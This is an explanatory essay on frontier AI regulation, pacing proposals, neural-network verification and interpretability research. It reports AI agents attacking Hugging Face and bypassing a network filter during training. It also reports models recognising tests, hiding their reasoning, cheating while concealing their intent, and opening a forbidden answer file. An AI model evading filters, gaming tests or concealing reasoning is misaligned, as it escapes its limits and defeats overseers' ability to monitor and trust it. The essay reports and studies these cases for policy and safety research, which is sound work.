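In the US, states have legislated first. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. They must also summarize for the state the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's usual 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028.

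A bipartisan draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated in Congress in June would have gone further on audits. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. The table compares this draft and three of the laws with Russell's proposal.

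| Law or proposal | Who is covered | What they must show | To whom | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (enforceable since August 2026) | Makers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for systemic risk | Technical records; for the riskiest models, tests, risk reduction and incident reports | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
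| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Frontier developers, mostly those above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, reports on new models and incidents | The public and the state | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | The public and the state | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
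| Federal draft (June 2026) | Frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | Safety plan, risk disclosures before release, compliance with the plan | The public, licensed auditors and a Commerce Department office | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Russell's proposal (2023) | Licensed AI providers | That the system won't cross red lines | A new agency, before release | Removal from the market and 10% of annual revenue |

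For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, the penalties would differ enormously. One violation in California would cost it at most $1 million, or about ten minutes' revenue. Under the federal draft, a violation that lasted all year could cost $365 million. The EU could fine it $1.5 billion, and under Russell's rule it would lose $5 billion and the product.

The laws also let developers decide much of what they have to show. Under the federal draft, auditors would check whether a company had followed its own safety plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass while one with an ambitious plan failed. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept another as its real policy. He supports audited risk reports but doubts that lawmakers can specify them in a way that a determined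 company couldn't game.

Auditors need some oversight too, and two Californian bills from 2025 addressed this. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would publish a list of them and take complaints of misconduct. SB 813 proposed that state-approved private bodies certify AI systems, and an early version gave certified developers some protection from lawsuits. That protection would encourage companies to volunteer for certification, but also tempt them to look for the most lenient certifier. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as taking the opposite view, that complying with safety laws should not shield a company from liability.

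Federal policy is unsettled. In December 2025 Donald Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the order met opposition from both parties. The June draft would also have stopped states from regulating how developers build models for three years, which might have removed the state rules in the table before New York's took effect. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has since been rewriting the FRONTIER Act, another bill she wrote with Obernolte, so that it would override only weaker state laws. She may go ahead without him. Her version would add audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement.

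### The July letter

Audits check how carefully a company works, but not how fast. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the group included senior executives. One count based on LinkedIn's staff figures found that the group made up nearly 10% of Anthropic's employees, about 3% of OpenAI's and about 2% of Google's and DeepMind's. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

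In the open letter, which Mowshowitz reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that competition puts each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

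Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would each earn $30 billion a year if both slowed down. If only one slows, it earns $10 billion and its rival earns $40 billion. If both race, accidents and extra costs leave them with $20 billion each. Each company earns $10 billion more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and each earns $10 billion less than if both had slowed down.

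In this invented example, a penalty of more than $10 billion for racing would change both companies' choice. None of the fines in the table is large enough, but the power to take a model off the market might be sufficient. An agreement could also work if each company could check that the other was keeping to it. Otherwise, each would have to trust its competitor when billions of dollars were at stake.

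### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying the models of that time to prevent later ones from misbehaving would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He came to favor slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the attack on Hugging Face showed him what a group of misaligned agents could do. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

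He would first have each company give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, examine how it trains its models and report incidents. Bank regulators already place supervisors inside some banks. At OpenAI, an outsider with a duty to report might have raised the alarm in May, when the people in charge missed the significance of the early signs.

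His second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help, partly because competitors who agree to hold back a product can break competition law. The third step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments, including China, to the extent that this can be verified. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants to keep advanced chips from China so that it can't overtake the US during a slowdown. That may make an agreement harder to reach, since China would have to accept limits proposed by a competitor trying to hold it back.

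Amodei says pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed to admit evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also backed Amodei, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would leave much of the danger Amodei describes, because unreleased models can still escape from tests and speed up AI research.

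In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation should require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. By then evaluators had started work at Anthropic. Mowshowitz says that evaluators across the companies have less access than employees, partly because developers want to protect trade secrets. This matters because the other steps rely on evaluators to show whether anyone has slowed down.

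### What the companies paused and promised

Altman said the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios. In August the company said it had stopped for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted its outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

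On 20 September, another OpenAI agent bypassed a network filter during training and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would also pause all other tool-using training, evaluation and operation of its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

No law required these pauses, and they presumably cost the companies money. But each company chose what to stop, set its own condition for restarting and judged whether it had met that condition. A few weeks is probably long enough to repair a sandbox, but hardly long enough to find out why training produced the behaviour.

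Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of internal rules first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that commitment. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, though it would publish safety roadmaps and risk reports. The prisoner's dilemma explains the change quite well, since a company that stops alone may lose its place without making the world much safer. The change also shows that a company can abandon a voluntary promise when keeping it would be a competitive disadvantage.

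The latest promises are voluntary too. On 29 September the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's Amodei as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

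### Arriving later at the same place

In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti argues that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction, because the companies would still be building something no one can control. Nate Soares is just as critical of the July letter. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, he says that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately. He also doubts that security measures could restrain a system that was rapidly improving itself.

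Amodei replies that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to work on alignment. Suppose superintelligence would carry a 50% risk of catastrophe if it arrived today, and research cuts that risk by a fifth each year. The risk is then 32% if it arrives in two years, and about 20% if companies slow down and it arrives in four. But if research cuts the risk by only a fiftieth each year, the same delay lowers it from 48% to 46%, and Miotti is nearly right. Slowing down might also slow the research, since safety researchers now use AI agents.

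Even the favourable case leaves a one-in-five chance of catastrophe. This is the stronger form of Miotti's objection, because a slower schedule doesn't set how safe a system must be before anyone may build it. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get there first, but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find out. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every country joined it, which would show how much of his opposition is about China.

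A pacing law could answer Miotti by setting a condition for further development. It might forbid the next, more capable generation of models until independent evaluators had confirmed that the current generation stayed within its instructions. If no developer could ever meet that condition, the slowdown would become a halt, just as Russell's standard of proof might become a ban.

### Rules that protect the leaders

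Rules that make an industry harder to enter can benefit the companies that already lead it. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.04% of revenue for a developer earning $50 billion, but all the revenue of a start-up earning $20 million. Roeland Decorte, who founded an AI health company, told Taylor that the same large companies, academics and politicians dominate the discussion of regulation, and that founders like him hardly take part.

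People on very different sides have raised this objection to pacing. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes China's Global Times, which accused the US of using "regulatory monopolies" to hold China back. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself, noting that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei presents pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which gives some support to critics like Eisman who suspect AI companies of using talk of danger to hold off competitors.

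A revenue threshold solves much of the problem for start-ups. Decorte's company would have no obligations under the federal draft unless it both trained one of the most powerful models and earned more than $500 million a year. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors but had not yet sold anything would be exempt, however capable its models were.

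Limits on the speed of development are more likely than audits to protect the leading companies. If every company must improve its models at the same slow rate, the leading company keeps its lead. A fairer rule would restrict only models above a certain level of capability. Other companies could then catch up to that level, though they would be racing to reach it.

Open-weight models are another source of suspicion, because they let small companies compete without training a frontier model of their own. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic did not sign an open letter defending these models, though the company says it has never advocated banning them. A licence that required developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model, as Russell proposed, would in effect forbid new open-weight models. That might be justified for a model that could carry out a large cyberattack, but the remaining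 companies would profit from the restriction.

A rule can protect both the public and a monopoly. The best safeguard is probably to keep the leading companies from writing the rules or choosing the inspectors. Amodei and Karpf disagree less here than it may seem, because both want legislation. But in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow, and he wants companies to set standards together while they wait for laws. The longer the laws take, the more likely governments are to adopt the standards the leading companies have already agreed on.

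## How far trained networks can be understood and verified

Russell would require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it, and how much they can show depends on what anyone can find out about a trained network. Researchers can now prove some things about networks and explain others, but they still lack the evidence that critics most want. Boiten and Miotti both start from the premise that people can find out very little, which was a fair summary a few years ago but is now too general.

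### Bounds for one unit and for many

Formal verification calculates which outputs are possible for a given range of inputs. Take a unit whose output is max(0, 2a − b), where a is between 0.9 and 1.1 and b is between 0.4 and 0.6. The output is smallest when a is smallest and b is largest, which gives 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2, and largest in the opposite case, which gives 2 × 1.1 − 0.4 = 1.8. These two calculations cover every input in the ranges, which testing could not do because there are infinitely many. Engineers call the method bound propagation, because the ranges they get for one layer become the inputs for the next.

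The method starts to lose precision at the next layer. Suppose a second unit computes max(0, a + b), which must lie between 1.3 and 1.7, and a third subtracts the second unit's output from the first's. Going by those ranges alone, the result could be anywhere from 1.2 − 1.7 = −0.5 to 1.8 − 1.3 = 0.5. But to reach 0.5, a would have to be 1.1 in the first unit and 0.9 in the second, and both units receive the same a. The true difference is a − 2b, which ranges from −0.3 to 0.3. The calculated range is 1.0 wide when it should be 0.6. If the error grew by the same factor at every layer, the range after ten layers would be about 165 times too wide.

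These errors can make the check reject a network that meets the requirement, but any network that passes does meet it.

Verification programs regain some precision by splitting the problem into cases. If they handle a from 0.9 to 1.0 and a from 1.0 to 1.1 separately, the calculated range shrinks to between −0.4 and 0.4. More splits shrink it further but create more cases to check. Halving the range of every pixel in a 100 by 100 picture would create 2 to the power of 10,000 cases. Better programs also track how each output depends on a and b. This gives the exact answer here because both units always have positive outputs, but it is less precise wherever a unit might output either zero or something positive. Katz and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the general problem is NP-complete, so the time every known method takes grows exponentially in the worst case.

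### From collision avoidance to photographs

Katz and colleagues tried their method on networks built for ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to avoid other aircraft. The networks were meant to replace a table of advice of about two gigabytes. Each of the 45 networks has 300 units and about 13,000 weights, and receives five numbers that describe the two aircraft's positions, directions and speeds. One requirement is that a network must never advise that all is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The researchers proved this for all 42 networks to which it applied. For another requirement, they found a case where a network broke the rule, which is as useful to an engineer as a proof.

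Since 2020 an annual competition called VNN-COMP has set problems like these for verification programs. Eight teams took part in 2025, and a program called α,β-CROWN won, as it had every year since 2021. The competition has included networks as large as VGG-16, an image recogniser from 2014 with about 138 million weights, though many of the problems for that network let only a limited number of pixels change. A model with a trillion weights is more than 7,000 times larger than VGG-16 and about 75 million times larger than one of the collision-avoidance networks.

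Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Müller and colleagues (2023) did this in *Certified Training* with a standard set of small photographs. Their network recognised 52% of the unaltered photographs, and they could prove that it would still give the right answer on 35% if each colour value changed by up to about 3%. Ordinary networks recognise more than 95% of the same photographs, but without such a proof.

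Another approach works on networks of any size because it uses only their outputs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) added random noise to many copies of a photograph and took the network's most common answer. If the majority is large enough, a theorem shows, with high statistical confidence, that no small change to the original photograph can change that answer. On ImageNet, the collection behind the 2012 contest, the answer was both right and guaranteed for 49% of photographs. The guarantee covered only changes no larger in total than altering one colour value of one pixel by half its range.

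So size is a serious obstacle to verification but perhaps not a permanent one. The larger limitation is that most of these proofs establish only stability around one input. A proof that slight noise can't change a network's classification of a mammogram doesn't show that the classification is right, and the next mammogram needs a new proof. Even the proof of stability can fail in practice, because verification programs may treat arithmetic as exact while computers round. Jia and Rinard (2021) used those rounding errors to fool networks that a verifier had passed.

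### Honesty has no formula

The requirement for ACAS Xu was easy to write down because distance, angle and speed are already numbers in the network's input. Proving a chatbot honest would first require stating which replies count as honest in every possible conversation.

If a traveller asks whether the 9.15 train is on time and the timetable is part of the conversation, an engineer could write a rule that compares the reply with the timetable. There is nothing to compare the reply with when the traveller asks whether a business plan is sound. The same sentence might also be an honest mistake from one model and a lie from another, depending on what each had learned in training. Honesty is partly a relation between what a system says and the information it holds somewhere in its weights.

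Faster verification programs would not be enough to prove that a network is honest. Engineers would also need a reliable way to find out what the network represents, which is a question for interpretability research. For some jobs, supporters of guaranteed safe AI can avoid this problem by proving things about a gatekeeper instead of the network.

### The cat-and-car neuron

Researchers have explained some small networks almost completely. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2023) describes a network that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. The network turned each number into an angle and added the angles, much as someone adds five hours to nine o'clock and gets two. It still worked after the researchers removed the parts their explanation treated as irrelevant.

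Larger networks seemed much harder to explain because their units, usually called neurons, appeared to respond to several unrelated things. In InceptionV1, an image recogniser made by Google, one neuron responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. If so, a combination of neurons represents each concept. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of three neurons in which the first and second firing together mean cat, the first and third mean chair, and the second and third mean bread.

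Many researchers therefore trained a second network to untangle the first into such combinations, which they call features. This worked well on toy models in 2023, but later results were disappointing. As Astral Codex Ten recounts, different teams got different features from the same model. A feature that seemed to represent "God" could also respond to text unrelated to religion. In practical tasks such as detecting lies, using features mostly worked no better than simpler methods.

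*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Nick Cammarata published on 15 October 2026, argues that the field took a wrong turn. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped discover the cat-and-car neuron. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata describes reopening the familiar pictures and wondering for a few seconds what they had in common. He decided that the neuron detected V shapes. According to the Hindustan Times, it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

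Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things developed in a more orderly way than this suggests. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He compares this to a branch sprouting smaller branches. Someone who watched the neuron during training could see how each response led to the next, even though the finished neuron might look like an arbitrary mixture.

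He also attributes part of the problem to the design of InceptionV1. He reports that ordinary improvements to its architecture, with the same training data and number of weights, made 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, where earlier researchers had found almost none. When he trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, neurons in the smaller ones represented broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, but did not mix unrelated ones. If other researchers confirm this, opacity depends partly on how developers design a network, and a regulator could reasonably ask them to use designs that are easier to interpret.

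### From 1.7% to 90%

Much of the excitement about the essay came from a few percentages, which don't all measure the same thing.

| Model and year | What Cammarata and his colleagues counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons interpretable by the project's most generous measure | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles with one main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |

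GPT-2 XL is an early language model with 307,200 neurons. The first two rows both cover this model, and a random sample of 500 has a margin of error of only about 4 percentage points. The difference between the rows must therefore come almost entirely from better tools and a different standard. Nobody has published how much each contributes.

The figure for Qwen3-32B, a newer open-weight model, comes from a preliminary audit. A neuron in such a model can have a positive or negative output, and the audit counted these two directions, or poles, separately. A neuron with one job at each pole would therefore pass twice, even if the two jobs were unrelated. Another 7% or so of the poles had two related jobs, and Cammarata's team did not yet understand 2% to 4%. Cammarata acknowledges that much depends on judgement. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to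 people around him, so its score depends on how weak a response the auditor counts and whether the auditor treats Trump, the hats and those people as one thing.

Neel Nanda, who figured out how the adding network works and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still look like mixtures. His criticism has some merit, because if "iy" and "do it yourself" count as one job, an ingenious observer could probably find a link between most pairs of jobs.

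The Hindustan Times reports that Nanda also worries that people could understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron for pointed objects might be harmless by itself but form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons and even more groups of three, so an auditor can't examine every combination.

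Cammarata answers that explanations support each other. Each neuron that researchers explain limits what its neighbours could be doing, as a solved crossword clue limits the words that cross it. This would help a good deal with ordinary behaviour, for which there is plenty of text to check an explanation against, but less with a combination of neurons that matters once in a billion uses.

Mowshowitz considers the essay good work that people oversold, and he says the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. Some of the warmest praise came from OpenAI staff, including Dean Ball. OpenAI had talked to Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. But Ball also cautioned, in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, that Cammarata might be wrong, or might be right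 about the neurons and wrong about what follows from them.

### The technical paper and the first outside support

On 10 November, Goodfire published the promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It studied another Qwen model and shifted the argument from what a neuron seems to mean to whether a description of it leads to correct predictions. This is a better test, because a description that only sounds plausible should lead to wrong predictions.

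Researchers first removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word, rose by only 2.9%. Its predictions therefore depend mostly on a small number of strong activations, which are also the easiest for people to describe. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron studied. Given only the description, another model could distinguish text that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word fragments.

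The 95% figure is good evidence that the descriptions are informative, but an auditor would need more. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000, and the predictions are wrong for 5% of the passages on which it fires and 5% of those on which it doesn't. Among 100,000 passages, the predictions would correctly identify 95 of the 100 on which the neuron fired, but would also wrongly include about 5,000 on which it did not.

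A harder test was to switch a neuron off and replace it with behaviour simulated from its description. Where the neuron responded strongly, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The remaining 27% is a large gap for anyone who wants a guarantee. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have unrelated functions. One of their neurons mostly concerns Colorado but occasionally concerns tornadoes, and an inspector is most likely to miss the occasional function.

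Cammarata co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent replication. The nearest thing to one so far is *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic. They looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire, and found that it contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They found that the neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent related concepts, although many of them usually have to be changed to make the model get the fact wrong.

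One of their examples shows why researchers still argue over how to count a neuron's jobs. A neuron in a Llama model helps produce the name John whether the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has two unrelated jobs if judged by its inputs, but only one if judged by its output. The 1% figure concerns two concepts at the same moment, so it doesn't confirm Cammarata's 70% or 90%, which concern a neuron's jobs over all its uses.

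Regulators have more reason to care whether these methods help to catch a bad model. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports mixed results. Neurons chosen for the purpose detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviour that someone had deliberately hidden in a model. In tests of methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, they helped to show that most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, although the model's answers alone would have suggested it was gone.

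### Representations that a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper Anthropic published in July 2026, describes patterns of activity inside Claude that correspond to things the model could put into words, whether or not it does. Anthropic calls the part of the model's activity that holds these patterns the J-space. If investigators can read the J-space, they have a source of information besides what the model writes.

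Without activity in the J-space, Claude loses its ability to reason across several steps, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Anima, Bicameral*. This is the best sign that the activity matters, since the J-space seems to take part in the reasoning rather than being only a by-product of it.

The method looks for what a model can put into words, so it may miss patterns that no word fits. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel mostly criticizes Anthropic's hints at consciousness in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, published in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. But he also complains that experiments on language models are very hard to control, and that earlier results that looked like introspection may have duller explanations. He thinks the new paper is unlikely ever to go through peer review.

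Developers also cannot simply find a harmful concept in a network and remove it. Astral Codex Ten notes that models tend to relearn a removed concept somewhere harder to find, and that if removal were easy, a developer could delete the concept of deception and be sure the model was honest.

### Tests that a model can recognise

People can still test a model when they can't prove or explain how it will behave. A long run of tests without failures puts a statistical limit on the model's failure rate, but only if the tests resemble real use, and language models have become good at telling tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) had several models rate how likely it was that records came from tests rather than real use. Given one record of each kind, the best model would have rated the test record as more likely to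 be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

Tests provide weaker evidence when a model recognises them as tests. Suppose a model recognises nine out of ten tests and always behaves well when it does. If a developer runs 3,000 tests without a failure, only about 300 of them are informative. The developer can then claim a failure rate below 1 in 100, rather than the 1 in 1,000 that 3,000 informative tests would support.

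Conventional software can also behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen's engineers wrote code that recognised an official emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust until the test was over. Researchers caught the company by measuring its cars' emissions on the road. The equivalent for a chatbot is to sample its behaviour in real use, with no sign that it is being tested. This is a poor way to look for rare, disastrous behaviour, because the first instance found may already have caused a disaster. Models can also mistake real use for a test, as when Mythos 5 concluded that the real internet was a simulation.

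Models' written reasoning has helped investigators a lot, and they used it to learn why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But it may be becoming less reliable. Booth's TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* reports that models can be selective about what they write when they suspect that someone is watching. They can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned in the autumn that agents may now be able to hide their reasoning, according to Știrile ProTV's *Cea mai nouă teorie despre „neuronii” IA influențează temerile*.

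Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour. When Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI penalised a model for writing that it intended to cheat, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. A developer who penalises incriminating reasoning may therefore remove the evidence without changing the behaviour.

Goodfire has tried to get round this by using signals from inside the model. A probe is a small program, often little more than a single artificial neuron, that estimates from neurons' activity whether a certain concept is present. Booth describes an experiment in which models solved maths puzzles with access to an answer file they had been told not to open. Under ordinary training, they learned to look almost every time. Goodfire says that penalising them when a probe detected cheating sharply reduced it. But it has tested the technique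 only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems. A larger model might also learn to cheat in a way that the probe misses, just as OpenAI's model learned to keep quiet, so somebody would need to check the result with a separate probe that was not used in training.

### Which claims about opacity hold up

Researchers have explained small networks in detail, and descriptions of single neurons in large ones often yield correct predictions, so the claim that nobody can understand anything inside a neural network is now wrong. Boiten's claim that networks have no meaningful parts also looks too strong. His practical point is easier to defend, because the parts that researchers have found have no specification to check them against.

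Critics are right that nobody can currently guarantee that a frontier model has the property people care about. Researchers have not expressed that property as a formula, built a verification program that could handle a model of that size, or explained what its neurons do in every combination. Such a guarantee has not been shown to be impossible, but nobody has come close to producing one.

Whether the evidence is good enough depends heavily on the use. A hospital can measure a tumour detector's error rate on thousands of scans, and there is no reason to expect the detector to behave differently in a test. Understanding its neurons would mainly help catch mistakes like the asthma score. For an agent with free access to the internet, tests cover a tiny part of what it might do, the agent may recognise that it is being tested, and its written reasoning is becoming less reliable. The critics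 seem right that neither testing nor interpretability is yet enough for such an agent.

A blind test of auditors could change minds on either side. An independent group would plant hidden behaviour in some large models but not others, then ask auditors to identify the altered models without knowing what to look for. Marks and colleagues (2025) ran a small version of this at Anthropic, in which three of four teams found a hidden objective; the fourth had no access to the model's internals or training data. If auditors found nearly all the planted behaviour in frontier models with few false alarms, even in models trained to conceal it, it would be much harder to maintain that nobody can read a network's goals. If they kept passing models that later misbehaved, optimists about interpretability should change their minds.

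Boiten would have to give up most of his argument if someone proved, piece by piece, that a large network meets a useful requirement. Gross and colleagues (2024) have done something like this for tiny networks that pick the largest of a few numbers. Their proofs became shorter and tighter as they understood a network better, but the small errors they couldn't explain added up. This will be a bigger problem in larger networks.

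Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of this for today's models and still doubt that it would hold for a superintelligence. Cammarata's essay bears on this doubt, since he claims that bigger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. Other researchers can test his claim by applying one fixed standard to models of increasing size and seeing whether the unexplained share falls or rises.

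## Whether a ban can be defined and enforced

Lawmakers who want a ban have to define which systems are illegal in terms an engineer can apply before building anything. Better interpretability may one day let an inspector determine what a given network can do, but lawmakers need the definition much earlier. They also need a way to catch people who build illegal systems anyway, including people in other countries.

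### The legal definition of AI

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in 2021, defined AI using a list of techniques in an annex: machine learning (including deep learning), expert systems and other logic-based approaches, statistical methods, and search and optimisation. Read literally, this definition covered a program that fits a straight line to last year's sales. Such lists also go out of date, so the draft let the Commission add techniques later.

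The final Act dropped the list and defines an AI system mainly by what it does. Such a system works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The Act's introductory text excludes programs that only follow rules written entirely by people. But the Commission's 2025 guidelines count early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, because these systems draw inferences from knowledge that experts supplied. MYCIN and a neural tumour detector would therefore both be AI under the Act.

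This definition suits a law that regulates by purpose, but a ban on neural networks would again have to name a technique, and techniques are easy to disguise. The single unit that scored spots on a scan computes max(0, 2 × brightness + 3 × raggedness − 2). A programmer can write the same calculation as a rule: if 2 × brightness + 3 × raggedness is more than 2, output the excess, and otherwise output 0. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) shows that whole networks with activation functions like this one can be rewritten as a tree of such rules. The tree for a large network would be too big to be practical, but a company could train a small network, convert it and sell a program with no network in it. To prevent this, the law would have to ban a way of making programs, and an inspector can't always tell from a finished program how it was made.

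*The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), a US discussion draft, does not treat neural networks as a separate class either. It lists them only as an example of systems "designed to think or act like a human". Its definition also covers software that solves tasks requiring human-like perception or planning, whatever method it uses.

MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give a further reason to avoid a ban by method. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they warn that banning only machine learning might encourage researchers to race towards superintelligence with a new kind of AI that the ban didn't mention. Their draft agreement and the two bills that lawmakers introduced in September 2026 are all bans by capability.

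### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in late September. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill defines an AI system as superintelligent if it outperforms people at most kinds of intellectual work or is capable of planning and bringing about humanity's destruction or loss of power. The bill would permanently ban building or deploying such a system.

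The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set rules. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune these systems or deploy unreleased ones, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Afterwards, companies would need a charter from the department. Each advanced system would also need federal approval before deployment, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

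Under a proposed US bill, people who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that this applies to company decision-makers and to individuals acting without a company, and that companies could lose their authorisation and assets.

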